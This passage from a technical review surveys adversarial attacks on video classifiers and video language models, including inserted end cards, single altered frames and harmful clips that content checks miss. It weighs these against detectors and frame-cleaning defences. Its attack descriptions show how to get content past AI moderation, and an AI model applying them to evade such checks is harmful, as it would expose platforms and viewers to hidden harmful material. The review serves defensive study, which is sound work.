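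$$\min_{E}\ \lambda\lVert E\rVert - \ell\bigl(y, J(\hat X)\bigr)$$

where *ℓ* measures the model's error and *λ* sets how much a large change counts against the attacker.

When Chen and colleagues computed the changes separately for each video and model, the label became wrong for 95.1 to 100 per cent of the videos that had been labelled correctly, depending on the model and collection. In one of the paper's examples, a model still labelled a video "BenchPress" after the researchers added an unaltered end card, and switched to "Surfing" only when they added the computed changes. This fits the random-position test of 2017, in which an ordinary picture that filled about 8 per cent of the sample left the labels mostly unchanged.

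However, the end card made the attack easier. The changes it needed were 1.7 to 14 times smaller than when the researchers altered original frames. The researchers suggest that putting the same card in every video makes the videos look more alike to the model, which brings each one closer to the boundary between labels.

Success became much less certain under harder conditions:

| How Chen and colleagues computed the frames | Aim | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
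|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each video, on the model under attack | Any wrong label | 95.1% | 100% |
| Once for many videos, on the model under attack | Any wrong label | 2.3% | 98.4% |
| Separately for each video, on the model under attack | One chosen label | 27.4% | 98.1% |
| On the five other models | Any wrong label | 2.0% | 77.6% |

The last row is closest to an attack on a closed service, where the attacker has to compute the frames on other models and hope that they transfer. The average success rate in that row was 34 per cent, and it was below 7 per cent for two of the six models. Some of the models were also weak on unaltered videos. On one of the two collections, the models' accuracy on these videos ranged from 34.5 to 94.9 per cent.

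Chen and colleagues expected viewers to take the added frames for a normal ending, but did not test this. A real end card stays on screen for several seconds, whereas two frames at 25 fps last 80 milliseconds, so a viewer might see a flash of text instead. The attack also depends on the model reading the end of the clip. A service that samples only the first frame of every second would skip both added frames unless one fell at the start of a second.

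### One frame in 32

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) altered a single existing frame in a clip of 32, about 3 per cent of the model's input. They used 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, ten for each of 400 actions, and tested three action-recognition models that were among the best at the time. They had white-box access to the models and limited the change in each colour value to between 2 and 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the share of videos that received a wrong label.

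| Model | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Any wrong label counts as a success, even one close to the correct label. In the paper's main example, the model labelled a video of someone arranging flowers as "peeling apples".

These rates are for the frame position where each model was weakest. In I3D, every fourth frame, starting with the third, was much more vulnerable than the others. The model's first layer processes five neighbouring frames at a time and moves forward two frames at each step, and the next layer halves the number of steps again. The first layer also weights the last of its five frames most heavily, at 0.10 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the other four. As a result, some frames have far more influence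 than their neighbours.

SlowFast showed a similar pattern for a different reason. One of its two branches reads all 32 frames and the other reads every fourth frame, and the vulnerable frames were exactly the eight that both branches read. The third model, ir-CSN, treats all frames evenly in its first layers and showed no such pattern. It was vulnerable at every position, and with changes of up to 16 levels, even the least effective position produced a wrong label for 75.4 per cent of videos.

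The 2017 position test on Google's service also found that one position in a regular cycle mattered more than the rest. The other positions had no effect on the service's labels, whereas in these open models they had a smaller effect. Hwang and colleagues could explain the pattern from each network's design, which nobody outside Google could do for the service. They also found the same vulnerable positions by adding random noise to one frame at a time, which requires no knowledge of the model's internal values.

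Unlike the 2017 researchers, Hwang and colleagues tested whether viewers noticed the changes. Fifteen people watched pairs of three-second videos, an original and an altered version, and said whether they noticed a difference. They reported a difference less often for these pairs than for pairs of identical videos, so there was no sign that they could see the changes. When they saw the altered frames as still pictures for two seconds each, they often noticed the larger changes.

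This is evidence that people can miss a faint change to one frame even when they are looking for it. It doesn't show that they would miss an inserted picture of a car, because the largest change in the test was 16 levels, and two unrelated photographs may easily differ by 80.

The researchers then looked for a single change that would work on any video. A change computed from 1,500 videos produced wrong labels for more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new videos on all three models. They also considered live video, where an attacker cannot know at which frame the model will start reading. Altering four frames in every 32 worked wherever the model started, with success rates above 70 per cent. However, these changes were 32 to 64 levels, at least twice the largest change in the viewer test, so there is no evidence that viewers would fail to notice them.

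### Why so few frames can change a label

Altering 3 to 7 per cent of the frames would rarely fool a system that averages the frames' scores. Hwang and colleagues' models instead combine neighbouring frames from the first layers onwards, so changing one frame affects what the model computes for several others, and averaging does not limit the effect.

Processing frames one at a time doesn't by itself protect a model. CNN+LSTM, one of the six models in the end-card experiments, describes each frame separately and then passes the descriptions, in order, through a network with a memory. When Chen and colleagues computed the end cards for each video, the model's label became wrong every time on both collections. The important factor is therefore how much the combining step lets one frame influence the label. A network with a memory may give the final frames more influence because it processes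 them last.

The ordinary pictures inserted in 2017 replaced all the labels only when they filled at least half of the sampled frames. A computed frame can succeed with a much smaller share because it makes the model misclassify the picture itself. But the attacker needs the model's internal values or a sufficiently similar model, and the small changes must survive compression. Neither paper reports testing altered frames after lossy compression. Training a classifier to resist computed changes might help against the altered end cards, but not against an ordinary inserted picture of a car.

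### Video language models

More recent research has mostly tested video language models, and many of these experiments alter every frame. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, explain that models choose their frames in different ways, so altering only specific frames may fail when a model reads others. Altering every frame avoids this problem, but the results then do not show what inserting a few foreign frames could do.

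Zhang and colleagues trained a network to make faint changes to each frame of a video, shifting each colour value by at most 16 levels. They trained it against one small open model and tested the altered videos on seven others without using those models' internal values. The table gives the models' scores on MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos of 30 seconds to six minutes. Another language model graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

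| Model | Original videos | Altered videos | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.45 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (commercial) | 1.59 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (commercial) | 1.88 | 1.70 | 10% |

The paper's headline figure compares the attack with earlier ones. Across the seven models, the attack lowered scores by a total of 1.13 points, 22.8 per cent more than the total of 0.92 for the best earlier attack on each model. The scores themselves fell by about 10 per cent on average.

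That is a modest effect for an attack that alters every frame, and the attacker doesn't control what the model answers instead. In one example, a model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, probably because it could answer from general knowledge. Google's service, by contrast, returned only labels the attacker chose when the inserted pictures made up 2 per cent of the video. Hwang and colleagues computed their changes on the models they attacked, while Zhang and colleagues did not, so the smaller effect also doesn't show that language models are more resistant to attack than action-recognition models.

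Some evidence suggests that video language models dilute faint changes to single frames. *VidDoS* (2026) describes attempts to waste computing power by making models generate needlessly long answers. Changes computed separately for each frame had little effect, which the paper attributes to the way the models combine frames over time. A patch that was the same in every frame worked much better. These tests measured answer length, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the content would change.

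The work on driving videos by Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, comes closer to a test with only some frames altered. The first stage of their attack picks the frames that best match a caption of the video and alters the objects in them. The second stage also alters moving regions, to disrupt the way the model connects one frame with the next. On 85 driving scenes from the nuScenes collection, the success rates were:

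| Model | Selected frames only | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins (a driving model) | 37.6% | 47.1% |

These rates may overstate the attack's success, because Bin Jahlan and colleagues judged success by how many words the answers shared. A model that described the same scene in different words could count as fooled. The second stage changes both how the attack works and where it acts, so the higher rates cannot be attributed to the number of altered frames.

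### Harmful content that models miss

A 2025 study by Cao and colleagues examined the opposite problem, where a model fails to report something viewers can plainly see. The researchers combined 200 ordinary videos from a public collection with short clips of violence, crime or pornography, ten of each. The harmful footage appeared as a brief full-screen clip, as a small picture in one corner throughout, or as a see-through layer over the whole video. The researchers then asked five open models whether the video contained that kind of content, and counted how often the models answered no.

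| Model | Full-screen clip | Corner picture | See-through layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The figures are averages over the three kinds of content. Averaged over the models instead, the miss rate for corner pictures was 98 per cent for violence, 87 for crime and 76 for pornography. Zhu and colleagues later also found that models detected pornography far more often than violence or crime. They suggest that a model can recognise pornography from a still picture but may need to follow events over time to recognise the other two.

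The wording of the question should have helped the models by indicating what to look for. A request for a summary gives no such hint, so the miss rate for summaries could be even higher.

The model sometimes answered "yes" correctly without accurately locating or describing the harmful content. When the researchers asked for the time, position and nature of that content, the model gave the wrong time range in all nine published examples. In one case, it placed a four-second event almost 103 minutes into a video less than three minutes long. Some of the descriptions matched harmless parts of the original footage, and others matched nothing in the video.

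A model that answered no to every question would have a miss rate of 100 per cent, so a high miss rate is more informative if the model can recognise the same footage when it is easy to see. LLaVA-Video-7B passed this check, since its miss rate fell below 20 per cent when the corner picture was much larger. Cao and colleagues don't report the same check for VideoLLaMA2 or ShareGPT4Video, which missed almost everything, so some of those two models' misses may reflect a general inability to recognise the content.

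### Three causes in the design of the models

Cao and colleagues attribute the misses to three features of the models' design, the first of which is sparse sampling. If a model reads 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, a four-second clip has a 50 per cent chance of falling between them. ShareGPT4Video picks key frames instead of spacing them evenly, yet it also missed 98 per cent of the full-screen clips. The researchers conclude that the small number of frames matters more than the method of choosing them.

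Sampling alone would explain a miss rate of only about half in this example, but the measured rates were 93 to 100 per cent. In many of the tests, the model therefore probably processed a harmful frame and still answered no. One frame out of 16 is about 6 per cent of the sample, close to the share at which Google's service ignored randomly placed pictures in 2017.

Loss of visual detail may account for some of these cases. A video language model converts each frame into tokens, which are the units of input that its language component processes. If it reads *N* frames with *P* tokens each, the question takes up *L* tokens and the model's limit is *B*, then

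$$N \cdot P + L \le B$$

Many models stay within this limit by merging neighbouring tokens. Reducing a 14 by 14 grid of tokens to 7 by 7, for example, cuts the number per frame from 196 to 49. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, and ignoring those used by the question, this raises the maximum number of frames from 41 to 167. The model can process more of the video, but with a quarter as many tokens per frame, a small picture in a corner may blend into its surroundings. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the merging step, and confirmed that merging had discarded the harmful content in the cases they examined.

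The remaining cause is that the language component makes little use of the visual component's output. Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with a classifier that worked directly from the output of the model's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers. They tested both on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos in each category. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the classifier was much more accurate on the harmful ones, so the information was present in the encoder's output and got lost later.

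This comparison probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a classifier that only has to detect one kind of content has an easier task than a model that must answer any question. But the see-through layer is further evidence of the problem. It covered every sampled frame, so the models could not have missed it through sparse sampling, and it wasn't confined to a small corner. Making the layer more opaque barely improved detection in three of the five models.

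### One shared root, different remedies

Label replacement and omission both occur because the frames that the system samples don't represent the video proportionally. In label replacement, the inserted frames make up a much larger share of the sample than of the video, while in omission the missed content makes up a smaller share. Suppression happens after sampling, so it has a different cause.

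| Failure | Example | Share of the video | Share of the sample | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label replacement | One foreign frame per second at 25 fps | 4% | Up to 100% | Sampling positions that an attacker cannot predict |
| Omission | Four-second clip in a two-minute video | 3% | 0% | More frames, with no long gaps between them |
| Suppression | Small picture in the corner of every frame | 100% | 100% | More detail per frame and more weight on visual input |

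Random sampling protects the labels only if the service gives little weight to rare frames, but that rule can also hide a brief harmful clip. A service could use the same frames to label the video by what most of them show and to raise a separate alert if any of them shows something harmful. A person would need to check each alert, since a single misread frame could trigger one.

A model can also select frames by their relevance to the user's question. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the miss rate for short clips fell from about 90 per cent to an average of 16.7 per cent with one such sampler, but also shows that an attacker can manipulate the ranking. This method might even make label replacement easier, because a sampler that looks for cars would favour inserted pictures of a car, however few there were.

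Neither better sampling nor a different rule for combining frames would prevent suppression within the model. Restoring visual detail requires more tokens per frame, so fewer frames fit under the same limit and omission becomes more likely. Cao and colleagues also suggest giving visual input more weight when the model generates its answer, but they did not test this.

### From open models to a commercial service

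Experiments on open models can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but their success rates are a poor guide to how often a particular commercial service would fail. In the end-card experiments, frames computed on five models fooled the sixth between 2.0 and 77.6 per cent of the time, even though all six models did the same task with the same list of labels. A commercial labelling service may differ from these models much more than they differ from one another.

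Besides running a model, a service may re-encode an upload, change its resolution or frame rate, drop labels with low scores, combine several models, or send doubtful cases to a person. Even one of these steps can make an attack much less effective. In the work on relevance-based sampling, re-encoding the videos at a lower resolution reduced the success rate of the attack on the ranking by 48 percentage points.

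In the study of missed content, the researchers ran everything on two graphics cards, so they could test only fairly small models. They did not test commercial models either, but expected similar weaknesses because Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, reportedly also read 16 evenly spaced frames per video. Qwen3-VL, a more recent open model, can read up to 2,048 frames, or about 17 per second in a two-minute video. At that rate, a four-second clip could not fall between the frames, although later processing might still suppress it.

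Of the experiments described here, only the tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini used commercial systems. They measured answers to questions after faint changes to every frame, so they don't show what a labelling service would return for a video with a few ordinary, unrelated images inserted. None of the experiments repeated the 2017 attack on an open model. Doing so would show how inserting such images affects different ways of combining frames.

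## Tests of software that looks for inserted frames

At 25 fps, a viewer has 40 milliseconds to notice an inserted frame, but software can compare each frame with the ones on either side. This comparison takes little computation because the software doesn't need to recognise what the frames show. However, unaltered videos also contain sudden changes, so a detector's false alarms matter as much as the inserted frames it finds.

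### Comparing grey values

In April 2017, Hosseini and colleagues built a simple detector to imitate the way Google's service divided videos into shots. It converts each frame to shades of grey and counts the pixels at each of the 256 grey values, which gives the frame's histogram. It then compares each count with the same count in the previous frame and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. If *H_t(g)* is the number of pixels with grey value *g* in frame *t*, the change at that frame is

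$$v_t = \sum_{g=0}^{255} \bigl|H_t(g) - H_{t-1}(g)\bigr|$$

The next table works through the calculation for imaginary frames of 100 pixels with only three shades.

| Frame | Dark pixels | Medium pixels | Light pixels | Change from previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lion) | 20 | 70 | 10 | |
| 2 (lion) | 21 | 68 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 (car) | 60 | 15 | 25 | 106 |
| 4 (lion) | 20 | 69 | 11 | 108 |
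| 5 (lion) | 21 | 69 | 10 | 2 |

A single inserted frame produces two peaks, one when it appears and one when the original scene returns, whereas a cut produces only one. A detector can also check whether the frames on either side of a suspect frame match, as frames 2 and 4 do here, with a difference of only 2. They should match around an inserted frame in the middle of a shot, but not around a cut.

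Hosseini and colleagues marked a new shot at each large peak. Their frames had 150,000 pixels, and they set the threshold at 30,000 after looking at plots for several videos. A pixel that changes its grey value counts twice, once at the old value and once at the new one, so the threshold corresponds to a tenth of the pixels changing value. On Google's three sample videos, the detector's shot boundaries mostly matched those of the service.

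A histogram does not record where the pixels are, so comparing histograms is less sensitive to movement within a scene than comparing frames pixel by pixel. However, two quite different pictures can have similar histograms, and a frame that looks almost unchanged can have a very different one. For example, brightening every pixel by 10 grey levels changes many of the counts in a picture with large plain areas. This may explain why brightening one frame by that amount was enough to make Google's service mark a false shot.

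The researchers also hid real transitions by smoothing the frames around each cut to make the change gradual. Google's service then reported a single shot for each of the three sample videos, so a lack of detected shot boundaries does not prove that a video is unedited. But they smoothed only real cuts and did not test whether smoothing could hide an inserted frame that still changed the labels.

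### Shot boundaries as a sign of tampering

When the researchers inserted an image of a car every second into the still video of a building, Google's service reported 60 shots, an obvious sign of tampering. The sign would be weaker in ordinary footage, which has cuts of its own.

Each inserted car image should cause two sudden changes, so a service that marked both would have reported about 120 shots. The service may have merged the two neighbouring peaks, or it may have ignored one-frame shots. Hosseini and colleagues' own detector similarly discards any shot of fewer than ten frames. This makes the shot list tidier, but it also removes the one-frame shot that would have shown exactly where the inserted image was.

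Sampling about ten frames per second at random, which the researchers propose to make shot detection more robust, would also make tampering harder to detect. At 25 fps, it would miss any given inserted frame about 60 per cent of the time. A provider would need to run shot detection and tampering detection separately or with different settings, because the first works better if it ignores brief disturbances and the second has to look for them.

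### Traces left by editing and compression

Investigators who examine video evidence have a longer history of looking for added or missing frames. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into active and passive ones. Active methods rely on a digital signature or watermark that the camera or owner adds during recording. A signature would reveal a single inserted frame with near certainty, but an ordinary signature also fails to verify when a platform re-encodes the file, and most videos don't have one.

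Passive methods look for inconsistencies in the video itself. One uses the faint noise pattern that each camera's sensor leaves in its pictures, which a photograph from another source would lack. Tayfor and colleagues describe a test of this method on 1,920 altered sequences made from 120 videos. The method found more than 98 per cent of the alterations without any false alarms, as long as the researchers kept adjusting the settings. But the alterations were cropped and enlarged frames, so the test didn't measure how often the method detects inserted ones.

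Compression leaves another kind of trace. An encoder divides the video into runs of frames that each start with a complete picture. Editing the video usually means decoding it and compressing it again. If the editor has added or removed frames, the later frames no longer line up with the old runs, and some new runs contain frames from two old ones. Frames from different old runs are harder to predict from each other because the first compression distorted them slightly differently. The prediction error therefore tends to rise at regular intervals.

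This misalignment appears only if the attacker inserts frames instead of replacing them, but in both cases a foreign frame takes up far more space in the file than its neighbours.

A program can look for such irregularities without decoding the pictures. In *Video Forgery Detection by Bitstream Analysis*, Jean, Giguet and Charrier (2022) tested whether a method that examines the compressed data of video files in the common H.264 format could find inserted, deleted, duplicated and reordered frames. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of altered videos that the method finds). The method scored 94.9 out of 100 at telling altered videos from untouched ones, but only 70.3 at naming the type of alteration.

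*Interframe Forgery Video Detection*, a 2025 survey of methods for finding added, deleted and duplicated frames, collects many results of this kind. The table gives a selection.

| What the method examines | Kind of tampering | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors in the compressed file | Deleted frames | 96.9% accuracy |
| Movement between frames | Deleted or duplicated frames | Correct for 85% of deletions, 80% of duplications and 90% of originals |
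| Size of the change between frames, then similarity to the rest of the video | Inserted frames | 94.4% accuracy |
| Histograms | Forgery in general | 87.5% accuracy |
| Movement and distinctive image features | Reordered frames | 100% accuracy on 15 videos |

These figures come from different collections of videos, so they don't show which method is best. Some of the tests were also small, and even a perfect result on 15 videos is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The method based on movement wrongly flagged one in ten unaltered videos, which would be far too many for a service that checks every upload.

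None of the rates is for a single foreign frame that recurs every second. The closest is in the third row, for a method by Panchal and Shah. The method measures how much each frame differs from the previous one and flags frames where this difference is unusually many standard deviations from the video's average. It then compares the flagged frames with the rest of the video to check whether they came from somewhere else.

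Recurring foreign frames could weaken the first step, because they raise the average and the standard deviation. Suppose that a share *q* of the changes between frames are peaks of equal height, and that all other changes are close to zero. Each peak is then

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

standard deviations above the average. One foreign frame per second at 25 fps causes two peaks in every 25 changes, so *q* is 0.08 and *z* is about 3.4. This only just exceeds 3, a common cut-off for unusual values. With two separate foreign frames per second, *z* falls to 2.3, and a detector with that cut-off would flag none of them. Comparing each frame with its immediate neighbours, as in the table of grey values, avoids the problem.

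A detector for duplicated frames might work better if the attacker inserts the same picture each time, as in the 2017 tests, but not if the inserted frames come from a second video.

### Checking whether neighbouring frames agree

Research on adversarial examples has produced detectors that look for frames inconsistent with the ones around them. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow to estimate how each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame. It then moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to create a substitute for the current frame. A model analyses the real frame and the substitute, and a large disagreement between the two results suggests that someone has altered the real frame.

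The method detected more than 95 per cent of altered frames, and the rate stayed almost the same when the attacker also tried to fool the detector. A check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. If that is the time for one frame, checking all 1,500 frames of a one-minute clip would take 45 seconds to ten minutes.

Xiao and colleagues tested faint computed changes to pixels, not complete foreign pictures. Their supplementary results show the effect of larger changes. The scores below are for software that locates objects. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

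| Earlier frames used for comparison | Changes up to 2 levels | Up to 16 levels | Up to 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |

Larger changes were harder to detect, though using more of the earlier frames made up for most of the loss. This trend may not extend to foreign pictures, which are a much larger change. The software is unlikely to make a lion look like an Audi by moving its pixels around, so a classifier should label the rearranged frame differently from the inserted one.

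For object detection, however, Xiao and colleagues compared only the positions of the objects the model found, not their labels. A car in the same part of the picture as the lion could therefore pass the check. To work for labelling services, the method would also need to compare labels.

Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, compared labels directly. Their classifier labels each frame separately, and a frame counts as an exception if its label differs from the labels of both neighbours. If *f(n)* is the label of frame *n* and *T* is the number of frames, the share of exceptions is

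$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n}\bigl[f(n-1)\neq f(n)\ \text{and}\ f(n+1)\neq f(n)\bigr]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They treat a video as clean if *α* is below 0.175, as containing some altered frames if it is between 0.175 and 0.3, and as altered throughout if it is 0.3 or more.

A car stands out clearly among animals, but Jia and colleagues chose their thresholds for attacks that alter more frames. The result for the 2017 attack would also depend on which frames the detector reads. The table assumes a one-minute video at 25 fps in which all the original frames have the same label.

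| Frames the detector reads | Foreign frames | Share of exceptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | One every second | 0.04 | Clean |
| First frame of every second | One every two seconds | 0.97 | Altered throughout |
| First frame of every second | One every second | 0 | Clean |

In the second row, the alternating labels make the animal frames count as exceptions too. In the third row, the detector reads only car frames and finds no disagreement. A detector that reads every frame can detect each car, but it needs a much lower threshold for the video as a whole.

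Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms, and there already seem to be many. At their chosen threshold of 0.175, Jia and colleagues report 68 per cent precision and 88 per cent recall. They describe a test on 500 clean videos and 1,000 altered ones, but their figures can't all come from that mixture. At their lowest threshold, they report 58 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall, which would require 688 false alarms from only 500 clean videos. If they instead used equal numbers of clean and altered videos, the detector wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of the clean ones at 0.175.

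*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) also points out that Jia and colleagues evaluated their approach only in a black-box setting. Their results are therefore less informative than those of Xiao and colleagues about an attacker who knows how the detector works. Jia and colleagues used the detector mainly to decide how to repair a video before classifying it.

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, avoid both optical flow and frame labels. They average the frames before and after the current one and subtract the current frame:

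$$X_t^{tr} = \frac{X_{t-1}+X_{t+1}}{2} - X_t$$

Most of the unchanging background cancels out, so any alteration is easier to see. The effect on one pixel shows how the result would differ between an inserted frame and a cut.

| Event | Brightness in successive frames | Result around the change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign frame | 100, 100, 180, 100, 100 | 40, −80, 40 |
| Cut | 100, 100, 180, 180 | 40, −40 |
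| Foreign picture blended at one quarter | 100, 100, 120, 100, 100 | 10, −20, 10 |

Thakur and Li gave these difference pictures to a neural network they had trained to recognise random noise of varying strength, so it needed no examples of real attacks. They tested it on the UCF-101 action videos and the 20BN-Jester hand-gesture videos. In the tests where the attack altered only some frames, it changed nine of 40 in UCF-101 and four of 16 in Jester.

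| Collection | Frames altered | Frame detection rate | Video detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Some | 83.6% | 92.9% |
| UCF-101 | All | 83.5% | 88.3% |
| 20BN-Jester | Some | 75.9% | 80.7% |

The researchers counted a video as altered only if the network flagged at least three frames. A lower threshold flagged too many clean videos, and a higher one missed too many altered ones. Suppose, for example, that the network wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean frames, independently of one another. A clean video of 40 frames then has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, but less than a 1 per cent chance of three or more.

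The three-frame rule would not suit longer videos. At the same error rate, a one-minute clip at 25 fps would produce 15 false alarms on average, so almost every clean clip would exceed the three-frame limit. The network had also learned to recognise faint noise, which looks very different from an ordinary photograph. To detect foreign pictures, a simple limit on the size of the difference might work better, but Thakur and Li did not test one.

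### Flashes, fast edits and re-encoding

A camera flash can produce nearly the same signal as a foreign frame in these methods. The whole picture brightens for one frame and then returns to normal, which gives two histogram peaks with matching frames on either side. Lightning and stage lights can do the same. A detector could distinguish many of these flashes from foreign frames by comparing outlines, because a flash usually leaves the objects in the scene where they were. This would fail if the flash was bright enough to turn the frame almost white.

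The software can also wrongly flag fast edits as inserted frames. Trailers and music videos may contain shots of only a few frames, and an editor may accidentally leave a stray frame between two shots. Checking whether the surrounding frames match would rule out many of these false alarms, but it would also miss a frame inserted at a real cut.

Blended frames are harder to detect because they change the picture less. In the table above, blending reduces the signal to a quarter, and fast movement in the original scene could easily hide a change that small. Hosseini and colleagues don't report whether the blended frames that replaced the labels in 2017 also triggered new shots. A lower detection threshold would catch more blends, but it would also flag more flashes and ordinary movement.

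Re-encoding can remove evidence of an inserted frame or create false evidence of one. Converting a video from 50 to 25 fps may drop every second frame, including the inserted one. Some converters blend neighbouring frames when they change the frame rate, which can turn one clear inserted frame into two faint ones. Signs of repeated compression are also weak evidence of insertion on a platform where people upload clips they have trimmed, captioned or downloaded from elsewhere, since these clips may have been encoded more than once.

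Television companies automatically check programmes for faults such as black or frozen pictures, and for flashing that could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The usual safety limit is three flashes per second, so a video with one inserted frame per second could pass the flashing check even if each inserted frame caused a visible flash. A check for stray single frames would be more useful for detecting insertions.

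Under fixed sampling, the attack needs regular timing, which is probably a better clue than any single change. If ten unrelated disturbances in a 25 fps video each occurred at a random position within a second, the chance that they would all share a position is (1/25)⁹, or about 1 in 4 trillion. Some harmless causes are also regular, such as a warning light that flashes once a second, or an encoder that stores a complete picture every second and slightly changes the picture quality each time. A detector should therefore look for both regular timing and images that don't belong in the video.

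### When manipulated videos are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few videos are manipulated. Suppose that one upload in 10,000 contains foreign frames, and that a detector finds 95 per cent of those videos but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million uploads, the numbers would be:

| | Uploads | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
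| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

The chance that a flagged video is really manipulated is

$$P(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{95}{10{,}094} \approx 0.9\%$$

A reviewer would have to check about 106 flagged videos to find one manipulated video. Detecting every manipulated video would add only five correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

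A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per video is hard to achieve for a detector that checks every frame. A one-minute clip at 25 fps has 1,500 frames, so if a single suspicious frame is enough to flag a video, and errors are independent, the detector can wrongly flag only about one frame in 150,000. Requiring several suspicious frames in a regular pattern would make the target easier to reach.

The forensic test collections are too small to show whether a detector meets such a target. HTVD, for example, contains thousands of tampered videos but only 60 originals. A detector that flagged none of those originals could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 originals with no false alarms.

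A second check on the flagged videos could remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 47 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two methods that both react to sudden changes would make related mistakes, since the same camera flash could cause a false alarm in both. The mistakes would be less closely related if a histogram test were followed by a comparison of outlines or labels.

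The result also depends on where the videos come from. If a company knows that someone has tampered with its archive and suspects that one video in ten is affected, about 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On an open platform, a service could respond to an alarm by examining the video more closely rather than blocking it. If the service normally classifies one frame in 25, classifying every frame of the 1 per cent of videos that are flagged would increase the number of frames it classifies by about 24 per cent.

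## Tests of defences that clean the sampled frames

A detector can only flag a video. Most defences in research on adversarial examples instead try to repair each picture before the model analyses it, so that the model gives the right answer without human review. They work on frames the system has already sampled and do not change the model.

### What cleaning can remove

| Approach | What it does to a frame | What it should remove |
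|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Smooths out small differences between neighbouring pixels | Faint, fine-grained changes |
| Compression | Stores the frame with less detail, then decodes it | Fine detail that misleads the model |
| Reconstruction | Redraws the frame with a generative model or from pieces of clean pictures | Changes that make the frame unlike a natural picture |
| Random resizing | Changes the frame's size and pads its edges by random amounts | Changes that work only at one exact scale and position |
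| Patch removal | Finds a small region that doesn't fit its surroundings and smooths or masks it | A patch that the attacker has stuck onto the scene |

All five approaches assume that the attacker has disturbed a small part of an otherwise correct picture, or all of it very slightly. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have a brightness of 100, and an attacker changes them to 100, 104, 97 and 103. Smoothing brings them all to about 101, which removes most of the disturbance. If the attacker instead inserts a frame showing a car, in which the same four pixels have a brightness of 180, smoothing leaves them at 180, and nothing in the frame indicates that they should have been 100.

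An inserted photograph of a car should therefore still show a car after cleaning. This is an inference, because none of the studies described here cleaned a video with inserted pictures like those of 2017, but it follows from the purpose of these methods. A cleaner has to leave ordinary pictures recognisable, or it would spoil the labels of every unaltered video, and an inserted photograph is an ordinary picture. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes cleaning with generative models as an attempt to move altered pictures back among natural images, and an intact photograph of a car is already a natural image.

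In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cleaned unattacked videos that two action-recognition models had labelled correctly. The models still labelled 97 to 99 per cent of them correctly after JPEG compression, 98 to 100 per cent after a standard denoising method, and 91 to 98 per cent after the researchers' own method. An inserted picture of a car should survive cleaning about as well.

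A cleaner cannot restore the original frames if inserted pictures fill every sampled position, because it receives none of them. If the pictures fill half of the positions, the other half still shows the animals in the original video, but cleaning does not change the proportions of inserted and original frames.

Two of the 2017 variations suit these defences better. Salt-and-pepper noise in the first frame of every second disturbs an existing picture, so a denoiser might well have restored the labels. The car blended in at one-quarter weight is harder to remove, because it changes the frame far more than the attacks that most cleaners target and has the smooth shapes of a real picture, which a denoiser tends to keep.

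### How VideoPure works

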